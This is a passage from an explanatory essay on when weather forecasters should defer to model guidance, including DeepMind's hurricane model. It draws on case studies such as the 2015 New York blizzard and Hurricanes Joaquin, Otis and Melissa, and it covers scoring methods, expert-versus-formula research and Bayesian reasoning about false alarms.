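| European model | 24 or more |
| NAM | 24 or more |
| GFS | 6–12 |
| US short-range ensemble, range of runs | About 5 to 35–40 |
| **Official forecast, Monday afternoon** | **24–36** |
| **Observed** | **About 10** |

New York City and State had already closed roads and stopped public transport. *Where did the snow go?* (Borenstein and Mulvihill, 2015) reports that the storm passed about 75 to 100 miles east of its predicted track. *What Can We Learn from the NYC Forecast 'Bust'?* (Thompson, 2015) reports that Central Park got about 8 inches of snow, while Islip, 50 miles away on Long Island, got more than 20. The forecast of two feet or more was right for eastern Long Island and much of Massachusetts.

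#### Why forecasters chose the European model

Most meteorologists preferred the European model. Fountain (2015), in *Snowstorm's Forecast Was Mostly Right, Even if It Felt Wrong*, says that Sandy had particularly improved its reputation, but it had earned some of that trust over a longer period. Mass calls it the most skilful global model on average. Hot Air's *How meteorologists botched the blizzard of 2015* (2015) reproduces an analysis which says that the model was among the first to predict that the March 2001 storm would fall short of expectations, and that in 2015 it predicted heavy snow for New York in update after update.

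Forecasters also had a practical reason to distrust the GFS, which the Weather Service had upgraded that month. The agency's director, Louis Uccellini, told reporters that forecasters did not yet know the new version's quirks in their own areas. They relied on models they knew. This is more defensible than choosing the model that did best in the last big storm, but it doesn't explain why they gave so little weight to the British and Canadian models. The NAM's agreement was also weak evidence. Mass considered that model far less skilful than the GFS and wrote that many in the field wanted to retire it.

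Even a forecaster who trusted only the European system had reason to be less sure. According to ECMWF's account of its own forecasts for the storm, its ensemble on 25 January gave New York and Boston each a more than 80% chance of substantial snow, meaning roughly a foot or more. Boston's chance of exceptional snowfall then rose with each new forecast, while New York's chance of heavy snow fell to 60% and then to 40% as more ensemble members moved the storm east. By Monday morning, the European model's run was down to about a foot and a half for New York, according to the analysis in Hot Air. That was below the two-foot minimum in the official forecast, which was supposed to follow the European model.

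The US short-range ensemble also suggested that the official forecast was too high. Perhaps 30% of its runs reached the official range, so Mass roughly put the chance of an overestimate at about 70%. He suggested publishing a 30% chance of more than two feet, a 35% chance of one to two feet and a 35% chance of less than a foot. *Assessing the Ensemble Predictability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Saslo, Grumm and Greybush, 2017) later found that the actual forecast errors justified the ensembles' large spread. Forecasters who set this spread aside in favour of one model lost useful information.

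By late Monday, newer model runs were placing the heavy snow farther from the city, and Mass argues that forecasters should have dropped the prediction sooner. Weather Service staff discussed the delay by email two days after the storm. Richard Grumm, a science officer at the agency, joined the exchange with *here we go again* (Grumm, 2015), in which he asked why people act when they see a threat growing but not when they see it shrinking. "Once the jump was made, there was apparently no undo button," he wrote. Justin Arnott of the Gaylord, Michigan, office blamed the system more than the forecasters. He said they had to enter a single snowfall value into a grid, so they leaned towards the European model, which turned out to be wrong. He asked who could blame them, especially after Sandy.

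Uccellini defended the forecast, saying he would rather warn too much than too little. That is a serious argument for closing roads when there is a substantial chance of two feet of snow, but officials can close roads without telling the public that two feet is the minimum.

### Hurricane Joaquin, September and October 2015

Eight months later, the European model again disagreed with most of the others, and this time it was right. On Wednesday 30 September, as Hurricane Joaquin approached the Bahamas, the GFS and most other models predicted that it would turn towards the US East Coast, while the European model predicted that it would go out to sea. A sharp turn into the coast was no longer hard to imagine, because Sandy had made one.

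The National Hurricane Center compromised, but leaned towards the majority. Its *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 11* (2015), issued at 11 a.m., explains that the forecaster put the track east of the middle of the model guidance "out of deference to the ECMWF". By 5 p.m. the other models had moved further west, and the official track followed. The predicted five-day position moved about 135 miles west, from the sea off Delaware to the Chesapeake Bay. The center's *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 12* (2015) said that confidence remained low because "one normally excellent model" kept the storm far from the coast. The map's "cone of uncertainty" didn't show this disagreement because, as Henson points out, the cone's width depends on average errors in recent years, not on how uncertain the current storm's forecast is.

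The forecasters also knew what could settle the question. At 5 a.m. that Wednesday, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Joaquin Discussion Number 10* (2015) said that the eventual track seemed to depend on how far southwest the storm moved in the first 36 to 48 hours. The European and British models took it further southwest than the others did. By Thursday morning, Joaquin was about 80 miles south of the position officially forecast 24 hours earlier. This was early evidence for the European model's forecast, though it couldn't prove that the rest of that forecast would be right.

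By then the GFS had moved away from predicting landfall too. Yet the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 15* (2015) moved the official track only slightly east, leaving it west of the European model, the GFS, the British model and the consensus forecasts. The forecaster was waiting to see whether the next runs would change again, and the centre also tries to avoid back-and-forth swings in its track. As with Portland's heat, the forecast lagged behind the evidence as a result. By Friday nearly all the models correctly predicted that Joaquin would stay offshore.

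Cangialosi and Franklin report that the official track errors for Joaquin four and five days ahead were more than double the long-term average. This was mainly because the forecasts had not anticipated the storm's southwestward movement over the Bahamas. Brennan, Penny and Majumdar (2016), in *An Analysis of Model Track Forecast Errors in Hurricane Joaquin (2015)*, tentatively traced this to how the models represented the storm. The GFS made it too weak and shallow, while the European model had a deeper, stronger storm and moved it further south. Most public attention was on the US coast, but according to a NOAA assessment quoted by WorkBoat, the GFS's errors in the early track meant less warning for the Bahamas.

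#### How much one win is worth

The European model was right about Sandy, wrong about New York in January, and right about Joaquin in September. A forecaster who always trusted whichever model had been right the previous time would have chosen wrongly for both New York and Joaquin.

A single result is weak evidence of which model is better. Suppose that one of two models gives the better forecast in 55% of storms, and a forecaster who has no idea which model it is backs whichever one wins the first storm. There is a 55% chance that this is the better model, so the chance of backing the winner in the next storm is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%, which is half a percentage point better than tossing a coin.

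Famous storms also distort people's idea of the longer record. Henson notes that the European model and the GFS were virtually tied as the best performers on hurricane tracks from 2011 to 2014, a period that includes Sandy. Even a whole season's average can depend heavily on one storm. In 2015 the European model was the only one that consistently beat the official Atlantic track forecasts at 36 hours ahead and beyond, but Joaquin accounted for more than a third of the official four- and five-day forecasts that could be scored.

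### Hurricane Otis, October 2023

Before Otis struck, forecasters had no alarming model forecast to accept or reject. On the afternoon of Monday 23 October 2023, Otis was a tropical storm off southern Mexico with winds of about 50 mph. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 6* (2023) reported that Mexico had issued a tropical storm warning and a hurricane watch for part of the coast. In a later discussion, the Center predicted that Otis would become a hurricane, and Mexico issued a hurricane warning. The GFS model now agreed with the others on the storm's track, so the guidance was "much more tightly clustered than before".

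That agreement was only about where Otis would go, and the models were all badly wrong about how strong it would be. FOX Weather's *How did Hurricane Otis' record intensification catch advanced forecast models by surprise?* quotes the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross, who stressed that forecasters had not taken the middle ground between a strong forecast and a weak one. No computer model had shown the extreme strengthening.

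On Tuesday, the National Hurricane Center set its intensity forecast for Otis above most of the models because the storm was steadily strengthening. It also noted that a statistical index gave a higher than normal chance of rapid intensification, and said it might raise the forecast again later that day. Automation bias is therefore too simple an explanation, because the forecasters departed from the models in the right direction but by far too little. To justify a much larger change, they would have needed to know how often an index reading like that one comes before an extreme hurricane, and how often nothing unusual follows.

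At 7 p.m. on Tuesday, the National Hurricane Center issued a special update, *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* (2023). Winds had reached 125 knots (about 145 mph), and the centre now expected Otis to reach Category 5, the highest on the hurricane scale. By 11 p.m. winds were near 165 mph, according to the centre's *Hurricane Otis Tropical Cyclone Update* (2023). They had increased by about 115 mph in 24 hours. The storm's core came ashore in the greater Acapulco area overnight, and about a million people had had only hours to prepare for a storm of that strength. Mike Brennan, the centre's director, said in Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023) that they had been expecting a hurricane, but that a Category 4 or 5 had very different effects.

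Otis is the hardest of these cases to learn from because the guidance gave forecasters so little reason to doubt it. In Washington in 2013, a forecaster could have found the warm air and the airport's forecast of rain. In New York in 2015, several good models predicted less snow. The guidance for Otis would have looked reasonable to a forecaster, both on its own and compared with the other models.

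An ordinary-looking output usually gets less checking than a strange one. Because Joaquin was a threat and the models disagreed about it, the Weather Service flew a research jet around the storm and launched extra weather balloons, partly to bring the forecasts closer together. If every model predicts a modest storm, a busy office has less reason to spend time and aircraft checking whether they are all wrong. It will gradually learn how often alarming predictions fail, but it may learn much less about the unalarming ones. The hurricane centre's yearly scoring partly corrects for this by comparing the official six-hourly forecasts with the storms' actual positions and strengths, whether or not anyone found the forecasts surprising at the time.

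## Setting a default from the scored record of model and expert

The hurricane centre's yearly scoring can also help a forecaster faced with a hard-to-believe prediction. An overseer can check whether the model or the experts have been more accurate on this kind of case, and make it the *default* to follow the more accurate one unless the case at hand gives a good reason not to. The overseer should set the default before any dispute starts, because someone who already dislikes a prediction can usually find a past storm to cite against the model. By the end of 2015, a forecaster could cite Sandy and Joaquin in favour of the European model or the New York blizzard against it.

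### How to score a forecast

The simplest score for temperature forecasts is the mean error, which is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. The hurricane centre averages track errors and intensity errors (the difference between a storm's predicted and actual top winds) in the same way.

A mean error is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the storms were. In the hurricane centre's verification report for 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez, Reinhart and Papin (2026) therefore compare each forecast with a baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the behaviour of past storms. *Skill* is the percentage by which the forecast improves on that baseline:

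skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Two days ahead, the official Atlantic track forecasts missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average and the baseline by 190.6. The official error was 72% smaller, which is a skill of 72%. Adjusting for difficulty in this way can change how a season is judged. In 2025, the forecasters' skill at predicting intensity three days ahead rose to 50%, from 43% in the previous five years, even though their errors were 45% larger. The baseline's errors were 65% larger, so the storms were unusually hard to predict.

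Probability forecasts need a different score. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Both scores can mislead when the event is rare. A storm undergoes *rapid intensification* when its top winds increase by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in 24 hours, which happened in about 10% of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Someone who gave a 10% chance every time would get a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent beside 0.25, without ever warning that a storm was likely to intensify rapidly. The hurricane centre therefore uses the critical success index, which divides the number of correct predictions of the event by the number of times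 it was either predicted or observed. If 20 storms intensify rapidly and a forecaster predicts 15 cases, 10 of them correctly, the index is 10 / 25, or 0.4. A forecaster who never predicts rapid intensification is right about 90% of the time but gets an index of zero.

An overseer therefore has to split the record by the quantity being predicted, how far ahead the forecast is made, and how rare the event is. In the town from the first section, for example, a model might miss by 1.5 °C and the forecaster by 2 °C on 990 ordinary days, while on 10 record-breaking days the model misses by 8 °C and the forecaster by 4 °C. Over all 1,000 days, the model's mean error is about 1.6 °C and the forecaster's about 2.0 °C. The model is more accurate overall, but its errors are twice as large as the forecaster's on the days when people most need a warning.

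*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with scoring rare cases separately. If an agency scores only the days on which a record was broken, whoever always predicts a record will score best. The agency also has to score the days on which somebody predicted a record and none came.

### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would succeed. The formula did about as well as the professionals, or better, in all but one study.

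In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl drew on nearly 100 comparisons between experts and statistical formulas. The formula equalled or beat the experts in virtually every one. They insisted that a fair test give both sides the same information and try the formula on new cases, not the ones used to build it. In one of their examples, 29 judges used personality test profiles to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. A simple rule that added and subtracted a few test scores got 70% right. The judges averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

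Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) put numbers on the whole literature in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
| Experts clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

The formula was about 10% more accurate on average, and more experienced experts did not close the gap. In nearly half the studies, the formula and the experts tied, so an organisation that trusted its experts would have lost no accuracy but would have paid more for equally accurate predictions. The experts were more accurate in eight studies, and in most of those they had more information than the formula.

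A weather office should be careful about applying these results, because clinicians often never learn what happened to the people they assessed, while forecasters learn within days whether they were right and can correct themselves. The formulas were also simple enough for anyone to read, unlike a modern AI model. But in weather forecasting too, experience and confidence are poor evidence of who is more accurate, so an office has to compare the scores.

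### Experts working with a machine

Offices usually give the machine's answer to a person, who may change it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study of this arrangement in which clinicians looked for progressive brain dysfunction in test results. A decision rule got 83% of new cases right. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own and 75% when they could see the rule's answers. Seeing the answers helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by copying them.

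*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation and appeared in tasks where people had to make a decision. Results from tasks that involved creating something pointed towards a gain, but were based on much less data.

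How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer and when to trust the machine's.

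An office can therefore use the scored record to help predict whether human editing will improve the output. If the model has been clearly better on this kind of case, edits will probably make its forecasts worse on average, and the default should be to defer to it. If the experts have been better, the default should leave them free to edit. However, the evidence for any particular office is indirect. The experiments gave very mixed results, used older AI systems, and included few participants with anything like a hurricane forecaster's years of scored practice.

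### The hurricane centre and DeepMind's model

An official hurricane forecast is a combination of this kind. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI weather models in live forecasting for the first time, including one that Google DeepMind developed with the centre's help. The verification report compares the official forecasts with the average of DeepMind's ensemble on the same set of cases, so neither is scored on easier storms.

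| Average error in 2025 (official / DeepMind) | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / **26.4** | 81.4 / **66.5** | **168.5** / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | **27.3** / 27.5 | 52.6 / **45.3** | 111.9 / **87.3** |
| Atlantic intensity (knots) | **9.3** / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | **20.4** / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) | **7.9** / 8.6 | **10.5** / 12.9 | **14.2** / 16.7 |

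Whether DeepMind or the official forecast was better in 2025 depended on the ocean basin, the lead time, and whether the forecast was for track or intensity. On Atlantic tracks, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller three days ahead, though the verification report calls its lead there slight, and the official forecast was a little better at five days. On eastern Pacific tracks, the two were level one day ahead and DeepMind was 22% better at five. On intensity, the official forecast was at least as good at every range in the table, and clearly better in the Pacific.

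The centre also does well on the hardest intensity forecasts. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that for the Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly, the official forecasts had a higher critical success index than every model available in real time, including DeepMind's. The human forecasters compare better with the models in these rare cases than they do on average.

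Part of the gap in track accuracy may be deliberate. As with Joaquin, the centre gives up some accuracy to keep its forecast steady, which helps people planning evacuations. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (September 2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gave the example of Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii. DeepMind had the lowest overall track error, but its forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An agency that values steadiness should score it too, to see how much accuracy it is giving up.

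#### How many storms are in the record

The five-day Atlantic comparison covers 59 forecasts, which provide much less evidence than 59 independent forecasts would. The centre issues a forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm produces 21 five-day forecasts that the centre can score. Three such storms could supply all 59, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The three-day comparison covers 103 forecasts in the Atlantic and 87 in the eastern Pacific.

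The DeepMind model was not available at the start of the season, so the comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. That leaves 11 Atlantic storms. If two forecasts were equally good, one would still beat the other in at least 8 of 11 storms about 23% of the time.

A second season has strengthened the case for relying on DeepMind's track forecasts. Lowry reports Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and matched them on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, the centre's blend of models, which corrects each model's recent errors. But the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 did not form until October, so the figures cover Pacific storms and weaker Atlantic ones but no Atlantic hurricanes.

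The need for more than one overall ranking is even clearer with other models. The physics-based European model nearly matched the official five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, but in the eastern Pacific its intensity forecasts were worse than the simple baseline at every range. Its AI counterpart also forecast track well, but Lowry calls its intensity forecasts "absolutely atrocious". In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that would have cut its 2025 intensity errors to about a third of their size, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

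### Melissa: how far the forecaster followed the model

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (185 mph), tying the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026), WeatherNext predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead with 80% confidence.

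The official forecast was already extreme at that point. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* says that five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm of 40 knots, the centre predicted a Category 4 hurricane of 125 knots over western Jamaica. Early in Melissa's life, the centre's official track had leaned towards the other models, which kept the storm moving slowly, rather than DeepMind's. The average of DeepMind's ensemble had turned the storm abruptly northeast, and many of its members had hit Hispaniola, the island east of Jamaica.

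By the morning of 25 October, when Melissa's winds were only 60 knots, about 40 of the 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble showed the storm reaching Category 5, as they had in previous runs. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Philippe Papin predicted a peak of 135 knots, at the top of Category 4. He mentioned the 40 members and wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty".

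Papin held back very little. The centre forecasts in five-knot steps, and one more step would have taken his forecast past 137 knots, where Category 5 begins. His figure was near the top of the guidance and closest to the average of DeepMind's ensemble. An ensemble's average can stay below Category 5 even when most members reach it, because they peak at different times and each peak is averaged with weaker winds from other members. Papin could therefore follow the average without forecasting the Category 5 that most members predicted.

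His reason was about the storm's behavior, not that Category 5 looked absurd. If Melissa had drifted close to Jamaica too soon, the land could have interrupted its strengthening, and the models disagreed more than usual about its movement over the next day and a half. He also openly cited the scored record, giving weight to the AI models' track forecasts because they had been the best of the season so far, and noting that DeepMind had been among the best on intensity.

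Six hours later, he raised the peak to 140 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) cites new evidence. Satellite and radar images showed an eye forming, and a microwave image showed a ring that often precedes rapid intensification. The forecast tracks had moved closer together, and one of the centre's physics-based hurricane models now also reached Category 5. In a later discussion, the centre counted 48 of the 50 DeepMind members at Category 5 and kept the peak at 140 knots, which turned out to be 20 knots too low.

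The delay probably did the public little harm. Forecasters had already told Jamaicans in the morning discussion to finish all preparations that day, and in the afternoon one they stressed that a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall differ very little in practice. Reinhart reports that, across the whole storm, the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead. So a forecaster who had published DeepMind's average every time would have done slightly worse on intensity, even though the model had predicted the extreme outcome. The centre also couldn't tell from the season's record whether to treat 40 members out of 50 as an 80% chance, because that would have required many earlier cases in which about 40 members had agreed on something so rare.

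### Isaias: a different winner for track and intensity

A year later, models disagreed about where Hurricane Isaias would make landfall on the US Gulf coast. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Panhandle, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane.

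Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes scores from HurriLab, a weather technology company. The scores combine track error with how closely an ensemble's members agree, so an ensemble scores badly if its members agree on the wrong track or if it is right only because they are widely scattered. DeepMind came first, followed by the European and American AI ensembles. The physics-based ensembles came last, with track errors more than double the five-year average, and predicted landfall at least a day too late. More than three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

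On intensity, however, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that DeepMind's model had done less well than the centre's blended forecast. An overseer who had already split the record into track and intensity would have expected roughly this, and could have set a separate default for each, leaning towards DeepMind on the storm's track and towards the blend on its wind speed.

The official track moved in that direction gradually. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that on the morning of 7 October the centre shifted its track east but left it west of both DeepMind and HCCA. The centre issued watches for wind and storm surge that day without waiting for its track to match those models, citing the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of its guidance. Agreement between DeepMind and the blends is also weaker evidence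 than it was in 2025, because some of the blends now include the DeepMind model and partly repeat its predictions. Dan Brown of the centre told AFP, in a story eNCA republished, that forecasters added the model to them in 2026.

### Is two seasons enough for a model nobody can explain?

Several people who know DeepMind's model best want a longer record. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that fully evaluating a new model takes a long time and that its success or failure on one storm shows little about its value. In Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, Franklin, whose own analysis ranked DeepMind's model first in 2025, said that it is harder to use than the European or American models. He said it looks for patterns in past data without being tied to physics, so it can come up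 with "sort of any answer".

DeepMind's researchers cannot fully explain the results either. Meteorologists had assumed that good intensity forecasts need a very fine grid, because the processes that strengthen a hurricane occur in a small area around its centre. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says that why the model can forecast intensity well with a 28 km grid is an open research question. In Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave of Colorado State University attributes the results partly to data the developers added on how past hurricanes had developed.

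The model also keeps changing, which shortens its record further. It produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, and Lowry told Meszaros that updates to AI models take months or even weeks. Scores from one version are only indirect evidence about the next. In January 2015, forecasters distrusted a newly upgraded American model for the same reason, but its forecast for New York was better than that of the model they knew.

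There is also a strong case for deferring to a model that is hard to explain and has a short record. Overseers can measure how often a model is right without knowing why, and the judges who were less accurate than a simple formula could have explained their reasoning at length. Physics-based models are easier to explain, but they missed the strengthening of Hurricane Otis, and forecasters did not anticipate that failure. Developers can also lengthen a short record by running a new model on old storms. DeepMind tested its model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024 and found that its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Such a test is weaker evidence than a live season, because developers know how the old storms turned out and can keep adjusting the model until the results look good. However, results from the live seasons that followed were consistent with the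 test.

Some of the scoring comes from people with a stake in the model. Franklin, Hogsett and Cangialosi are co-authors on DeepMind's paper, and Hogsett has since founded HurriLab. Their stake matters less for track errors than for opinions, because anyone can check a track error by measuring the distance between the storm's forecast and actual positions.

Hogsett also argued in the interview that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That is a fair description of the models in the centre's comparison for the 2023 to 2025 seasons, but the comparison excludes DeepMind's model, which has no three-year record. In the 2025 comparison, which includes it, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts at most ranges. Waiting several seasons before changing the default also has a drawback, because the agency keeps publishing the less accurate forecast in the meantime.

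The two sides are partly talking about different forecasts. For a storm's track one to three days ahead, a forecaster now has hundreds of scored cases from two seasons and can reasonably lean towards DeepMind's model without understanding how it works. An explanation would be much more useful for a kind of storm where the forecaster has few scored cases to go on.

### Records that no model has seen

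The most important gap in the scored record is weather outside the range of an AI model's training data. *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast with several AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models had matched or beaten the physics-based model on general tests of accuracy, but their errors on record-breaking events were larger at nearly every lead time. They predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the larger their errors became.

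These results are less affected by the forecaster's dilemma than a comparison on record days alone would be, because the researchers also looked at how often each model predicted a record. They did not test DeepMind's hurricane model, and the AI models they tested are several years old.

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained an AI model called FourCastNet on data without any Category 3 to 5 storms, then gave it the conditions that had preceded real Category 5 storms. It consistently predicted storms that were too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms there to some extent because it had learned from those in other basins. An AI model may therefore cope with an event that is new to a region if it has seen similar ones elsewhere.

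DeepMind trained its model on a database of nearly 5,000 past storms, including earlier Category 5 hurricanes. The model's prediction that Melissa, then a weak storm, would become one of the strongest on record was a remarkable success, but it had been trained on examples of such hurricanes. Its success with Melissa does not show how it would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

Results were less one-sided for the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. In *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2025), Pasche, Wider and colleagues found that AI models were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based forecast at individual places, but less accurate over the whole region and period. For a severe North American winter storm earlier in 2021, the AI models were substantially better.

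For now, a forecaster has reason to prefer physics-based guidance for predicting how far a record will be broken, even if an AI model is more accurate on average. But AI models are known to underpredict these extremes, so if the 46 °C forecast for Saturday came from an AI model, the forecaster cannot use these studies to justify publishing 41. If the physics-based model predicts 46 and the AI model predicts 42, the lower figure is weak reassurance, even though it looks more believable.

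## How much a surprising output should count against the model

Even if a weather office has decided to follow the model for temperatures three days ahead, its forecaster may still find a prediction of 46 °C absurd. The forecaster has some reason to doubt it, since very few days come near the record and 46 °C would exceed it by five degrees. How much that rarity should count against the forecast depends on how often the model raises false alarms.

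### Weighing rarity against false alarms

Let the event be a Saturday hotter than the town's record of 41 °C, and let the forecast be a model run that predicts one. There are two ways to calculate the chance of getting both, and they must give the same answer:

chance of the event × chance of the forecast if the event occurs = chance of the forecast × chance of the event given the forecast

An equation of the same form holds for Saturdays that stay below the record. Dividing the equation for record days by the one for other days removes the overall chance of the forecast and leaves *Bayes' rule* in its odds form:

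odds of the event given the forecast = prior odds × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

The *prior odds* are the chance, before anyone looks at the forecast, that the event occurs divided by the chance that it does not. The *hit rate* is the share of events that the model predicts. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, or how many times as often the model predicts a record before record days as before other days.

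As an invented example, suppose a record has a 1 in 1,000 chance on a day like this and the model predicts 70% of records. The table shows what would happen over a million such days at two false alarm rates.

| Invented example, per million days | False alarm rate 1 in 2,000 | False alarm rate 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Records the model predicts | 700 | 700 |
| False alarms | About 500 | 9,990 |
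| Likelihood ratio | 1,400 | 70 |
| **Chance that a predicted record occurs** | **58%** | **6.5%** |

A record is equally rare in both columns, and a forecaster would find the prediction equally hard to believe. But the forecaster should think a record more likely than not if the model has the lower false alarm rate, and unlikely if it has the higher one. The prior matters too, because if the chance of a record were 1 in 10,000, even the better model's prediction would come true only about 12% of the time.

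One town's history is too short to measure the false alarm rate, so the forecaster needs results from many places. Suppose the model has raised no false alarms there in ten summers, or about 900 days. A true rate as high as 1 in 300 could still give that result about 5% of the time, and at that rate a predicted record would have only a 17% chance of occurring.

### Why famous forecasts mislead

Without a measured false alarm rate, people tend to argue from cases they remember, such as the June 2021 heat wave and Hurricane Harvey. Those cases show that extreme guidance can be right. The false alarm rate depends on the days when a model predicted a record and nothing unusual happened, and people soon forget most of those. They remember the 2015 New York blizzard forecast because the city shut down for it, but hardly anyone remembers a forecast of 46 °C ten days ahead that was gone from the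 model's output by the next morning.

Specialists face the same problem when they choose examples. Lalaurette (2002), in *Early Detection of Abnormal Weather Using a Probabilistic Extreme Forecast Index*, introduced an ECMWF index of how far an ensemble departs from the model's usual weather. The case studies covered severe weather that had occurred, which Lalaurette acknowledged biased the results towards hits. But in a check of every forecast over five months, roughly 60 to 80% of the index's warnings of rainfall in the top 5%, issued about three to five days ahead, were false alarms. Random warnings would have failed 95% of the time, so the index had some skill, but Lalaurette thought most users would find so many false alarms hard to accept. More recently, Magnusson (2026), in *Prediction of Hot and cold extremes*, compared seven recent temperature extremes with one false alarm, a cold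 spell forecast for Warsaw that January. The comparison can show how forecasts of extremes develop, but it can't establish a false alarm rate because the eight cases were selected.

Scoring forecasts only after extreme outcomes also leads to the forecaster's dilemma, which Lerch and colleagues demonstrated with a simulation. Each outcome had a predictable part and a random part. An ideal forecaster's prediction exactly matched the predictable part, while an "extremist" always predicted 2.5 more than that, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1.

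| Mean squared error (lower is better) | All 10,000 cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | **1.61** |

The extremist was about ten times worse overall but looked better on the extreme cases. Many of those outcomes were extreme partly because the random part happened to be high, which no forecaster could honestly have predicted. The effect is strongest when the weather is hard to predict, and it disappears when the predictable part dominates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters therefore risk little by exaggerating if their forecasts are checked only after a disaster.

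Forecasters who don't exaggerate can face serious consequences. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which struck without a public warning and killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. The town's forecaster would therefore find every time the model predicted a record and count how often one followed.

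### Measured false alarms

Two measures of false alarms have almost the same name. The false alarm *rate* is the share of non-events for which the model predicted the event, while the false alarm *ratio* is the share of predicted events that did not happen. *Corrigendum* (2009), a correction to a paper on weather warnings, reports that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals used the terms inconsistently with their accepted definitions.

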